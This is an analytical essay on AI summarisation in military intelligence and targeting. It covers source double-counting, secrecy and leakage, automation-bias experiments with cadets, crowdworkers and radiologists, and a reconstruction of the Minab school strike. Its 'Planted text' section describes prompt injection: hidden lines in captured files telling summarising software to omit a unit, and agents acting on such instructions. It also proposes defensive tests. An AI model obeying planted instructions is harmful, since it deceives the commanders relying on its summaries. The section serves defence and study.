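Merging sources can do more damage than losing a caveat. Suppose that, before any report comes in, the odds that the sheds hold ammunition are 1 to 20, or about 5 percent. Suppose also that a report like the driver's is three times as likely to appear if the ammunition is there as if it isn't. This is a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. One report therefore raises the odds to 3 to 20, or about 13 percent.

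Suppose the driver's story appears in five reports: one from each of the two informants, one from an allied service that spoke to the first informant, one from a local news site, and an earlier digest that repeats the others. A reader who treats each report as independent evidence multiplies by 3 five times.

| Reports counted as independent | Odds | Belief that the sheds hold ammunition |
|---|---|---|
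| 1 | 3 to 20 | 13% |
| 2 | 9 to 20 | 31% |
| 3 | 27 to 20 | 57% |
| 4 | 81 to 20 | 80% |
| 5 | 243 to 20 | 92% |

The correct probability is still close to 13 percent, because the other four reports would exist whether or not the driver was correct. They might raise it a little if the people who passed the story on had checked it first. A 13 percent chance is a good reason to send a drone to look, but at 92 percent a commander might well order a strike.

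Retrieval makes it easier to mistake one source's story for independent confirmation, because five versions of the story match the question equally well and the model receives five passages that agree. The endnotes may not reveal the problem, because each document has its own identifier even when all five rely on the same person.

A model could also be good at catching the error, because software can quickly compare five accounts for shared phrases, dates and mistakes, which is tedious for a person. An office could tell its model to trace every claim to the earliest known source before counting how many sources support it. This works only if the file includes the source records.

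### What secrecy adds

A planner who doubts a summary may not have the clearance to read the original report. Agencies often write a "tearline", a version of a report that leaves out the most sensitive material so that more people can read it. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects the sources. Under Directive 206, agencies may have to trim or remove the sourcing in these versions, and an AI model that summarises a tearline can't restore what they took out. The planners who most need help judging a claim therefore tend to get the version with the least information about its source.

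Summaries deliberately omit some details, with good reason, to protect sources. A description such as "a driver who delivered to the sheds at night eleven days ago" would help a planner weigh the report, but it would also help the enemy find the driver. Putting the same code on everything derived from one person would show planners when reports that seem to confirm each other share a source, but an enemy who obtained several of them could use the code to work out who the person was.

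Summaries can also miss information held in a compartment, which is open only to people approved for a particular programme, whatever their general clearance. Suppose a compartmented intercept shows that the enemy built a group of sheds as a decoy. A model without access to the intercept will write a confident summary that treats the sheds as real, and someone who carefully reads everything in the same file will agree with it. Under Directive 505, some information is exempt even from discovery, so a search may not reveal that it exists. A human analyst with access can sometimes persuade a colleague to hold back without giving the reason. Software could give a similar warning only if it had access to the intercept, and even then an unexplained warning might reveal the secret.

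Combining facts can also create a secret. One report may mention a witness to the night deliveries, another may give the date, and a third may name the haulage company. None of these identifies the driver, but a good summary of all three might. Directive 505 tells officials who classify AI output to consider "classification by compilation", the principle that a collection can need more protection than any item in it. A model that combines thousands of documents will produce such collections all the time, and the labels on the source documents won't show that the result needs more protection.

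Leakage is the related risk that a reader gets material from above his access level. A model trained on secret reports may reproduce parts of them for someone not authorized to see them. Under Directive 505, agencies must judge whether each system could do this. If it could, its output takes the highest classification and the tightest restrictions of everything it has been exposed to, unless established guidance justifies a different marking. This default is safe, but it would put much of the output beyond the planners it was meant for, who would then need another summary at a lower classification.

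The usual alternative is to keep secret reports out of the training data and let retrieval fetch only what the reader may see. The software has to check permissions before the model receives the passages, because a model instructed to keep a secret may still reveal it. This design prevents many leaks, but two officers who ask the same question may get different answers without knowing why. The questions can also be revealing, since anyone who saw a series of them about one river crossing could infer that the headquarters was interested in it. Palmieri and colleagues report that several of the studies they reviewed consider commercial cloud services unacceptable for sensitive work because every query passes through another company's computers.

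Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from measuring these losses. Directive 505 requires agencies to audit their AI and test it for unexpected changes in performance, so some offices may know their error rates well, but the agencies' own staff review the audit results. An agency could publish how often its tools omit caveats and still keep the reports secret. Until one does, outsiders have to draw their conclusions from Firefox faults.

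### Planted text

An enemy who expects software to read the collected material can write content to mislead that software, a risk beyond the incomplete or wrong material discussed so far. For example, the enemy can plant hundreds of invented posts, which a model may present as broad agreement.

An adversary can also plant instructions in the documents being summarised. A language model processes the user's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it came from the user. A captured file might contain a line, perhaps where no human reader would look, instructing any software that processes it to leave out a certain unit. If the model follows that instruction, the summary will read normally but omit the unit. The risk is greater with AI agents, because an agent that can search files or send messages might act on a planted instruction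 instead of just writing a bad summary.

Developers can train models to ignore such text, clearly mark which text is collected material, and restrict what an agent can do. These measures lower the risk, but nobody can promise that they remove it. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed research showing how to poison the databases of threat information that some of these systems depend on, and how false claims spread among amateur investigators. An office could test its own model by planting harmless false instructions in practice files and counting how often the model follows them.

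### People lose caveats too

Supporters of replacing analysts with AI can reply that staffs have always worked from summaries, and that people also drop caveats when they are tired, short of space or keen to please. The record supports them. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies published an unclassified version of their secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. People wrote it without a language model, yet the Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that it left out many of the original's caveats and the names of the agencies that dissented. Iraq turned out not to have the stockpiles that the estimate described.

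An agency should therefore compare a tool with the staff officer who would otherwise write the digest, rather than reject it simply because it loses caveats. None of the studies described here measured how often such officers drop a caveat, so it is quite possible that a current model already does better. An agency could find out by giving both the same reports and counting the caveats, dates and dissents each keeps.

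Even if a model made errors no more often than human analysts, it could pose a greater risk if every headquarters used it. The summaries at all of them might omit the same caveat, and planners couldn't recover it by calling a neighbouring headquarters.

### Links, quotations and automatic checks

Links to sources are the most common remedy. They help a great deal when a reader doubts one claim and has the access and time to check it, but checking all 40 claims in a summary, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes. If two of the 40 are wrong, a reader who checks five at random has a 24 percent chance of finding at least one error. It makes more sense to check the claims on which the decision depends, such as what is in the sheds and who works near them. Links work best when they lead to the most original source, as Directive 206 asks, because a link to last week's digest would only confirm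 that the same sentence appeared there. Links can't lead a reader to something the summary never mentioned.

Quoted passages protect against different faults. According to Alansari and Luqman, summaries that paraphrase are more prone to hallucination than summaries assembled from sentences in the source. A direct quotation also preserves qualifiers such as "probably", provided that software copies the words from the file instead of having the model retype them. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if it omits context. A summary might quote an informant exactly, "Trucks unloaded crates at the sheds every night", but leave out the next sentence, in which he admits that he heard it from someone else. Quotations also carry the classification of the source, so planners with lower clearance may get a paraphrase anyway.

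The first of the two main kinds of automatic check uses software to compare each claim with the original reports. This should catch the invented calibre, since no report mentions one. Nirujan and colleagues trained models to detect faulty summaries of bug reports, and the best scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means no missed faults and no false alarms. However, the researchers had inserted the faults themselves, and mistakes that a model makes naturally may be harder to spot.

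The second kind of check works without the originals, so it might appeal to a headquarters that isn't cleared to see them. Software asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the bank BNY on seven sets of questions with four models, usually taking ten answers to each question. Often the model repeated the same mistake every time, which a check for disagreement can't detect. All the answers agreed on 39 percent of the questions the model got wrong in one general-knowledge set, and on 99 percent of those it got wrong in a set of short financial texts with easily confused names.

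Pawar and colleagues also tested methods that flag wrong answers using the probabilities the model assigned to its words. With GPT-5.4, the newest model they used, the best method on each set had a 67 to 81 percent chance of ranking a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. No method was best on every set. These methods are good enough to decide which summaries a person should read first, but passing them doesn't prove that a summary is sound.

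Both kinds of check start from what the summary contains, but to find omissions, the software has to start from the reports, list every caveat, date, alternative and dissent, and look for each one in the summary. Agencies could make that easier by storing these items in separate fields that software copies unchanged from version to version. The date of the driver's story would then reach the commander's slide however short the text became. This would still depend on somebody having entered the driver's name in the first place, and on the commander reading past the first line.

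## Automation bias: what it is and what experiments show

The fourth premise of the case for replacing analysts is that the officer who approves a summary will catch serious errors, such as leaving out the farm workers or turning one truck driver into several sources. That officer is usually the last person who can notice them. The main reason to doubt the premise is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Psychologists have studied it mostly in pilots, doctors and drivers. Few experiments have used soldiers or cadets, and none of those described below used intelligence analysts.

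### What counts as automation bias

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong directions from the system. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Their example of an error of omission is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, died. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, but none was about the trailer.

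Following bad advice doesn't always show bias. Suppose software identifies 95 of every 100 depots correctly, an analyst working alone identifies 80, and nobody can tell beforehand which five the software will get wrong. If the analyst always follows the software, she makes five mistakes instead of 20. All five look like errors of commission, but she was right to trust the software. She would be biased if she had stopped checking the files when a quick look would have exposed some of those mistakes. To distinguish justified trust from bias, an experimenter has to know how accurate the advice is and how well the person would do without it.

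Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. With the same numbers, an analyst who always preferred her own reading would make 15 unnecessary mistakes.

A third possibility is that the person is following orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that senior officers can set a standard procedure that requires staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The paper attributes the resulting errors to those officers, since the operator may not particularly trust the software.

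| Behaviour | Example from the depot | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | The officer approves "confirm" although the file says "probably". | Comparing the draft with the sources |
| Error of omission | The software doesn't flag the farm workers, so nobody asks about civilians. | Looking for civilians whether or not the software flags any |
| Justified trust | The officer accepts a translation from a tool with a good record. | Nothing needs fixing |
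| Algorithm aversion | The officer dismisses a correct warning that the sheds are a decoy. | Showing how often such warnings have been right |
| Obedience | Orders say to accept any site that the software rates above 90 percent. | Changing the orders |

### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. According to the 2024 paper by Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, so a person had to confirm the engagement, and did so even though the system had misidentified the target.

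That is an error of commission, but it is harder to say how much of it was due to bias. In guidance from 2002, the Army made automatic engagement the default and warned that operators have very little time to decide when facing a ballistic missile. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. An operator who confirmed quickly was partly doing what the Army had taught. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given crews a reason to trust it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005 and found a series of human and machine failures, with faults in the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

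The 2024 paper treats this as automation bias that an organisation had instilled in its own people. Under the 2026 paper's narrower definition, much of it was obedience rather than automation bias. The label matters because it affects the remedy. Teaching Patriot crews to be sceptical would have done little if their orders and drills still rewarded firing at once. Such training would also do little for an officer whose headquarters expects 80 signatures an hour.

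The *Vincennes* case is supposed to show the reverse. While fighting Iranian vessels in 1988, this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

The 2026 paper says the crew rejected the system's output, and cites the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. The 2024 paper says only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". The second account seems more plausible. People who distrust a display usually say so or look for another reading, whereas this crew reported the opposite of what the system showed. They may have misread the data because they expected an attack. They were in a battle, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*,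 a year earlier.

The Navy did teach its crews to be wary of the equipment, but the manual quoted on this in the 2024 paper dates from 1991, so it can't have influenced the *Vincennes* crew. The case is better evidence that a correct statement on the screen may have no effect on the decision. Similarly, an officer approving assessments could fail to read a caveat even if every summary included it.

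### Friend or enemy aircraft

Accidents show that such errors happen but not how often. To measure the rate, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The experiment went like this:

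1. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by a few visible features, then did five practice rounds with no time limit and were told after each whether they were right.
2. In ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with partly or wholly hidden features.
3. After answering, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either had "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it.
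4. They could then keep their answer or change it. In some rounds they received no advice and couldn't change anything.

The experimenters randomly decided whether each recommendation was right. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background changed their answers about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

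Reliance on the algorithm peaked among people with about average familiarity with AI, who scored only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The top end of the curve is less certain because few people scored that high. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The curve also measures more than automation bias, because it counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. A separate analysis partly deals with this by looking at the share of changes that corrected a mistake. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI helped people choose when to follow advice, which is more useful than following it less often.

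A bigger difficulty is that people did the task only slightly better than chance, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right when guessing would have given 2.5. Taking advice is reasonable for someone who is more or less guessing, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. An officer who can't judge an assessment is in a similar position, and it would be unfair to call following wrong advice a lapse of attention.

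### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed it in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups had the same average age, but 72 percent of the cadets were men, versus 43 percent of the civilians.

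The main analysis used only the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, because in some harder rounds nobody could have worked out the answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

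The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are lower than the 8.3 and 18.2 percent in the last row because they are shares of all rounds, including those with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. If the advice was wrong in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they followed it in 20 of roughly 258, or 7.8 percent. The same calculation gives 18 percent for civilians. The model-based rates in the last row are close to these because Kahn and colleagues calculated them only from rounds with wrong advice, while adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice score. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an agency that wants to know how often a bad recommendation will get past a reviewer.

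The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds had AI advice, which makes about 519 rounds with advice in total. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. The finding is therefore weak evidence on whether cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms.

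The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is large and better established, but its cause is less clear. Cadets learn about AI and about making decisions in war, which might explain the difference, but they were also much better at the task. They still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of that advantage. The civilians had also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues don't think that matters much, and they say they can't prove that training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

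The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. The level of testing made little difference to the civilians. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's uses but also more worried about its dangers. They tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians tended to agree.

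Several features of the experiment make it a poor guide to approving intelligence assessments:

- It couldn't detect errors of omission. When participants received no advice, they had no chance to revise their answer, so nobody could measure what they missed while waiting for an alert.
- Everything needed to check the advice was on the screen. An error in a four-page assessment may be visible only in a source record that the approver hasn't opened.
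- The cadets were about 22 years old and had no careers as analysts behind them. Kahn and colleagues want to see the experiment repeated with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers.
- People gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An approver normally reads the software's conclusion first, and that probably makes it harder to form a separate view.

Experience may protect people from automation bias less than one would hope. In a 2023 study of mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the least experienced were more likely to follow them. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

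### Checking what an AI extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task closer to an approver's job. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it giving a value for one type of emissions in one year, which was attributed to an AI. Participants had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had in fact written the statements, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of table.

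Each participant checked ten tables. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect, so that the researchers could test whether early impressions lasted. They scored only the other seven, four of which contained an error.

| Type of error | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A value that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

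Reviewers worked in favourable conditions, with the evidence right below the claim, every statement short, and the rules at the bottom of the screen. They still missed nearly a fifth of the simplest errors. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, about as long as the targeting specialist quoted earlier estimated it takes to sign off a target with Maven.

The 31 percent figure should be read with more caution, since it probably rests on a single table. The participants were crowdworkers with no training in emissions accounting, and trained analysts should do better at spotting a claim that breaks the rules of their own field. But the order of the results makes sense, because comparing two numbers is easy, while noticing that a correctly copied number is the wrong one to use requires knowing why the rule exists. In the one-line depot summary, a wrong date would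 resemble the first two types of error. Counting two informants as two sources would be closer to the third, because each report does say what the summary claims.

Beck and colleagues also asked half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. In targeting, that shift would make the results worse, because approving a wrong target usually does more harm than sending a good one back. Many offices unintentionally discourage rejections in the same way, by requiring a written reason to reject a draft but only a click to accept it.

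Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Fewer than half the participants had completed the attitude survey, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign scepticism, so some other trait may explain the difference. The experiment also had no group that extracted the values without AI, so it can't show how many of the errors people missed were caused by the AI's suggestions.

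### Radiologists who didn't trust the AI enough

Human reviewers can also add little value for reasons other than automation bias. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose old cases from chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, both or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the majority view of five specialists.

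The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and those who saw its estimates moved their own closer to them, but their average performance didn't improve. They did better when the AI gave a confident estimate and worse when it gave an uncertain one. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their diagnoses slightly.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's estimates too little weight and treating them as independent opinions, although they were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow on the image leads a radiologist to estimate a 70 percent chance of disease, and the AI's estimate is also 70 percent. If these were independent findings and the chance of disease was 50 percent before either one, together they would justify an estimate of about 84 percent. If both come from the same shadow, the right estimate stays close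 to 70 percent. An officer who reads a file and finds that the software agrees with her faces the same problem, as in the example of the two informants with one truck driver.

This study gives some support to the case for replacing analysts. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. If intelligence work is similar, human approval sometimes adds work without improving accuracy, and an agency could drop it for tasks where the software is reliable. But dividing cases this way depends on knowing which ones the software is likely to get wrong. The X-ray system gave a probability for each disease, whereas the methods Pawar and colleagues tested for spotting a language model's mistakes worked only moderately well.

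The clinical history helped because it contained information that the AI lacked, which suggests that a reviewer is worth having when they can add such information. An analyst who knows the river or has compartmented intelligence that the model can't access can do this, but an officer who sees only the model's summary can't, however careful she is.

### Why better software can increase the bias

In a 2016 review of earlier experiments, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An ordinary explanation is that checks on an accurate tool rarely find errors, and they take time when other work is waiting. If a tool is wrong once in 200 assessments and an officer approves 20 a day, she will see a wrong one about once every two working weeks. Checking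 a good tool less is partly sensible, so it is hard to say exactly when it becomes a bias.

As a model improves, the errors that remain may also be harder to see. It makes fewer obvious slips, such as wrong digits, so a larger share of its mistakes will be plausible claims that a reviewer has to think about. Reviewers also lose practice. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, some people worried that automation had left pilots with too few chances to fly the aircraft themselves, a version of the problem Bainbridge described in factories.

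An agency may still be better off with more accurate software, because fewer errors can get through in total even if people catch a smaller share of them. But a reviewer's record with an old model may overstate how well she will do with its replacement.

Beck and colleagues tested whether showing people three wrong answers in a row at the start would keep them alert, and found no effect. This isn't a good test of rare errors, though, because everyone then saw four more mistakes in the next seven tables.

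### Which remedies worked

| Remedy | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for the most accurate reviewers | Beck and colleagues | No meaningful effect |
| Early exposure to errors | Beck and colleagues | No meaningful effect |
| Making reviewers supply the right answer | Beck and colleagues | More errors missed, fewer false alarms |
| Saying how well tested the adviser is | Kahn and colleagues (2026) | Cadets adjusted their reliance, but civilians hardly did |
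| Explaining the AI and showing 50 worked examples | Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists still misjudged its advice |
| Giving reviewers information the AI lacks | Agarwal and colleagues | Slightly better diagnoses |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look. The bonus was only 75 pence and went to just the top tenth of participants. All the radiologists received the explanation and the examples, so they might have done even worse without them. Career consequences or months of practice could have effects that a short experiment can't detect.

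Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially with people who know little about AI. A fluent paragraph on why the sheds must hold ammunition could make a tired officer more willing to approve the strike. Asking her to open two source reports and write down how many people had seen the crates would be more useful, though it would take longer.

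Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find errors and another correct them, so that a reviewer could reject a draft without creating more work for herself. They haven't tested this. Warnings are easier to introduce, but the Tesla case is discouraging. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software with more prominent alerts and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update.

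Choosing sceptical reviewers might also help, though it would lead to more false alarms. An agency could choose them by how many planted errors each person finds rather than by questionnaire, because people soon learn what they are supposed to say about AI.

### How much an approver is likely to catch

The fourth premise is plausible for errors that someone can see by comparing a claim with a source on the same screen. Even untrained people caught about four in five of those. It is much less plausible for errors of interpretation. The only figure here comes from people who didn't know the field, and they caught 31 percent. Experienced analysts would probably do much better, but nobody has shown that they would catch nearly all such errors, and if a plan removes most analysts, there may be few left to handle approvals.

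The premise has almost no support when it comes to omissions. All the experiments described in detail here gave people a specific claim or estimate to consider. An officer approving an assessment also has to think of questions the software didn't cover, such as who works in the nearest shed. Mosier's study of pilots suggests that experience may not be enough for this.

People in these experiments also didn't approve everything a machine told them. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, and the radiologists gave too little weight to a good system's advice. However, the cadets could examine the aircraft themselves, as the radiologists could the X-rays, and the cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. In quasi-automated planning, the approver usually starts with the software's answer and may never see the evidence.

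## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was on a US list of military targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blame old data, haste and cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians, and say some personnel relied too much on AI. The strike is therefore relevant to whether the people who approve a target will catch a serious error.

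The Pentagon began its investigation in March and hadn't stated the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays The Atlantic's reporting. Most public knowledge of mistakes inside the US military comes from anonymous sources, above all those in Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's review, who should know the findings. But they chose what to reveal, and outsiders can't check their account against the Pentagon's report.

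### The school and the strike

The school building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the country's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that maps label the compound next door as a Guard cultural complex with a pharmacy, a gym and a sports field. Iranian maps also show living quarters for a Guard brigade about 165 yards from the school.

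*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the morning of the strike. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father who lived nearby picked up his son and drove to the supermarket. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving the school.

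A stray missile is an unlikely explanation. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that the pictures showed "very precise targeting" and that almost every building in the compound had been hit, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building was on a US target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran doesn't have (summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Officials cited by Bloomberg count two Tomahawks, Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports at least three missiles, and AP couldn't verify the number.

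Estimates of the death toll also differ.

| Who gives the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | About 150 at first, then 168; a March report cites at least 175 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, a London research group | 157 named, 157 to 168 in all | 123 |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Airwars has the best independent count, because it spent months matching names and identities in open sources. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted an Iranian-American journalist who said that only the regime had confirmed any deaths, and asked what 65 boys were doing in a girls' school. The first point was fair at the time, but Airwars has since documented the deaths independently. The school taught boys and girls in separate rooms, and the prosecutor's list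 has 73 boys and 47 girls.

### How the school stayed on the list

The US military had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. Its authoritative target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

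In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't linked to MIDB. Bloomberg's sources describe remarks about modifications to the site, whereas a US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because someone would have had to interpret a remark about a new wall, for example, but not a note that said "school". According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the database.

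Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by Middle East Eye. The Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. But a commercial image from 2018 already showed the playground. The age of the imagery therefore can't fully explain why staff missed a school, unless the military's image was much worse than the commercial one or they never opened it.

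### More than 1,000 targets in a day

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and the system recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* gives more than 2,000 for the first six days, while a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder gives over 3,000 for "the first days". The Pentagon later gave a figure of 13,000 for the first weeks. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the opening was twice the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003.

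Staff had prepared the target list beforehand, so the rate of a thousand strikes a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent judging each target. People involved in the review said that preparing proposed target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of the work into several minutes. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Cooper said publicly on 11 March that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions.

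The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No published account shows that a language model picked the school. The site was already in the database, with the wrong label, before anyone put it into Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. The software may therefore have moved the school up the target list, but nobody has published how it ranked the site or whether Claude was involved in the ranking.

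### The checks that didn't happen

The Pentagon used to have teams that mapped where civilians lived and worked, assessed who might be present at a target, and proposed less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them. He cut staff across several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because someone had decided to keep the group out of planning. The review wasn't required but had become routine. The officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

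Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts also stopped the office from updating the no-strike lists, which should include schools. He said people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there.

Centcom could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the site. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it's unclear whether it asked for vetting.

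Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though officials who spoke to Bloomberg couldn't explain why. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the data, and the job of spotting gaps or errors in the intelligence, were not the company's responsibility. The spokesperson also said that no evidence pointed to a failure of Palantir's software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

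Palantir has since added checks that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it or that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the checks had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many, how serious they were, or how many false alarms the checks had raised.

The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
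|---|---|---|
| The site looked like a school by 2018 | Commercial satellite images | Outsiders can check it |
| US missiles hit the school | Fragments, unnamed officials, UN investigators | Strong, though the US hasn't accepted responsibility |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg and AP | Fairly strong, but nobody has published the note |
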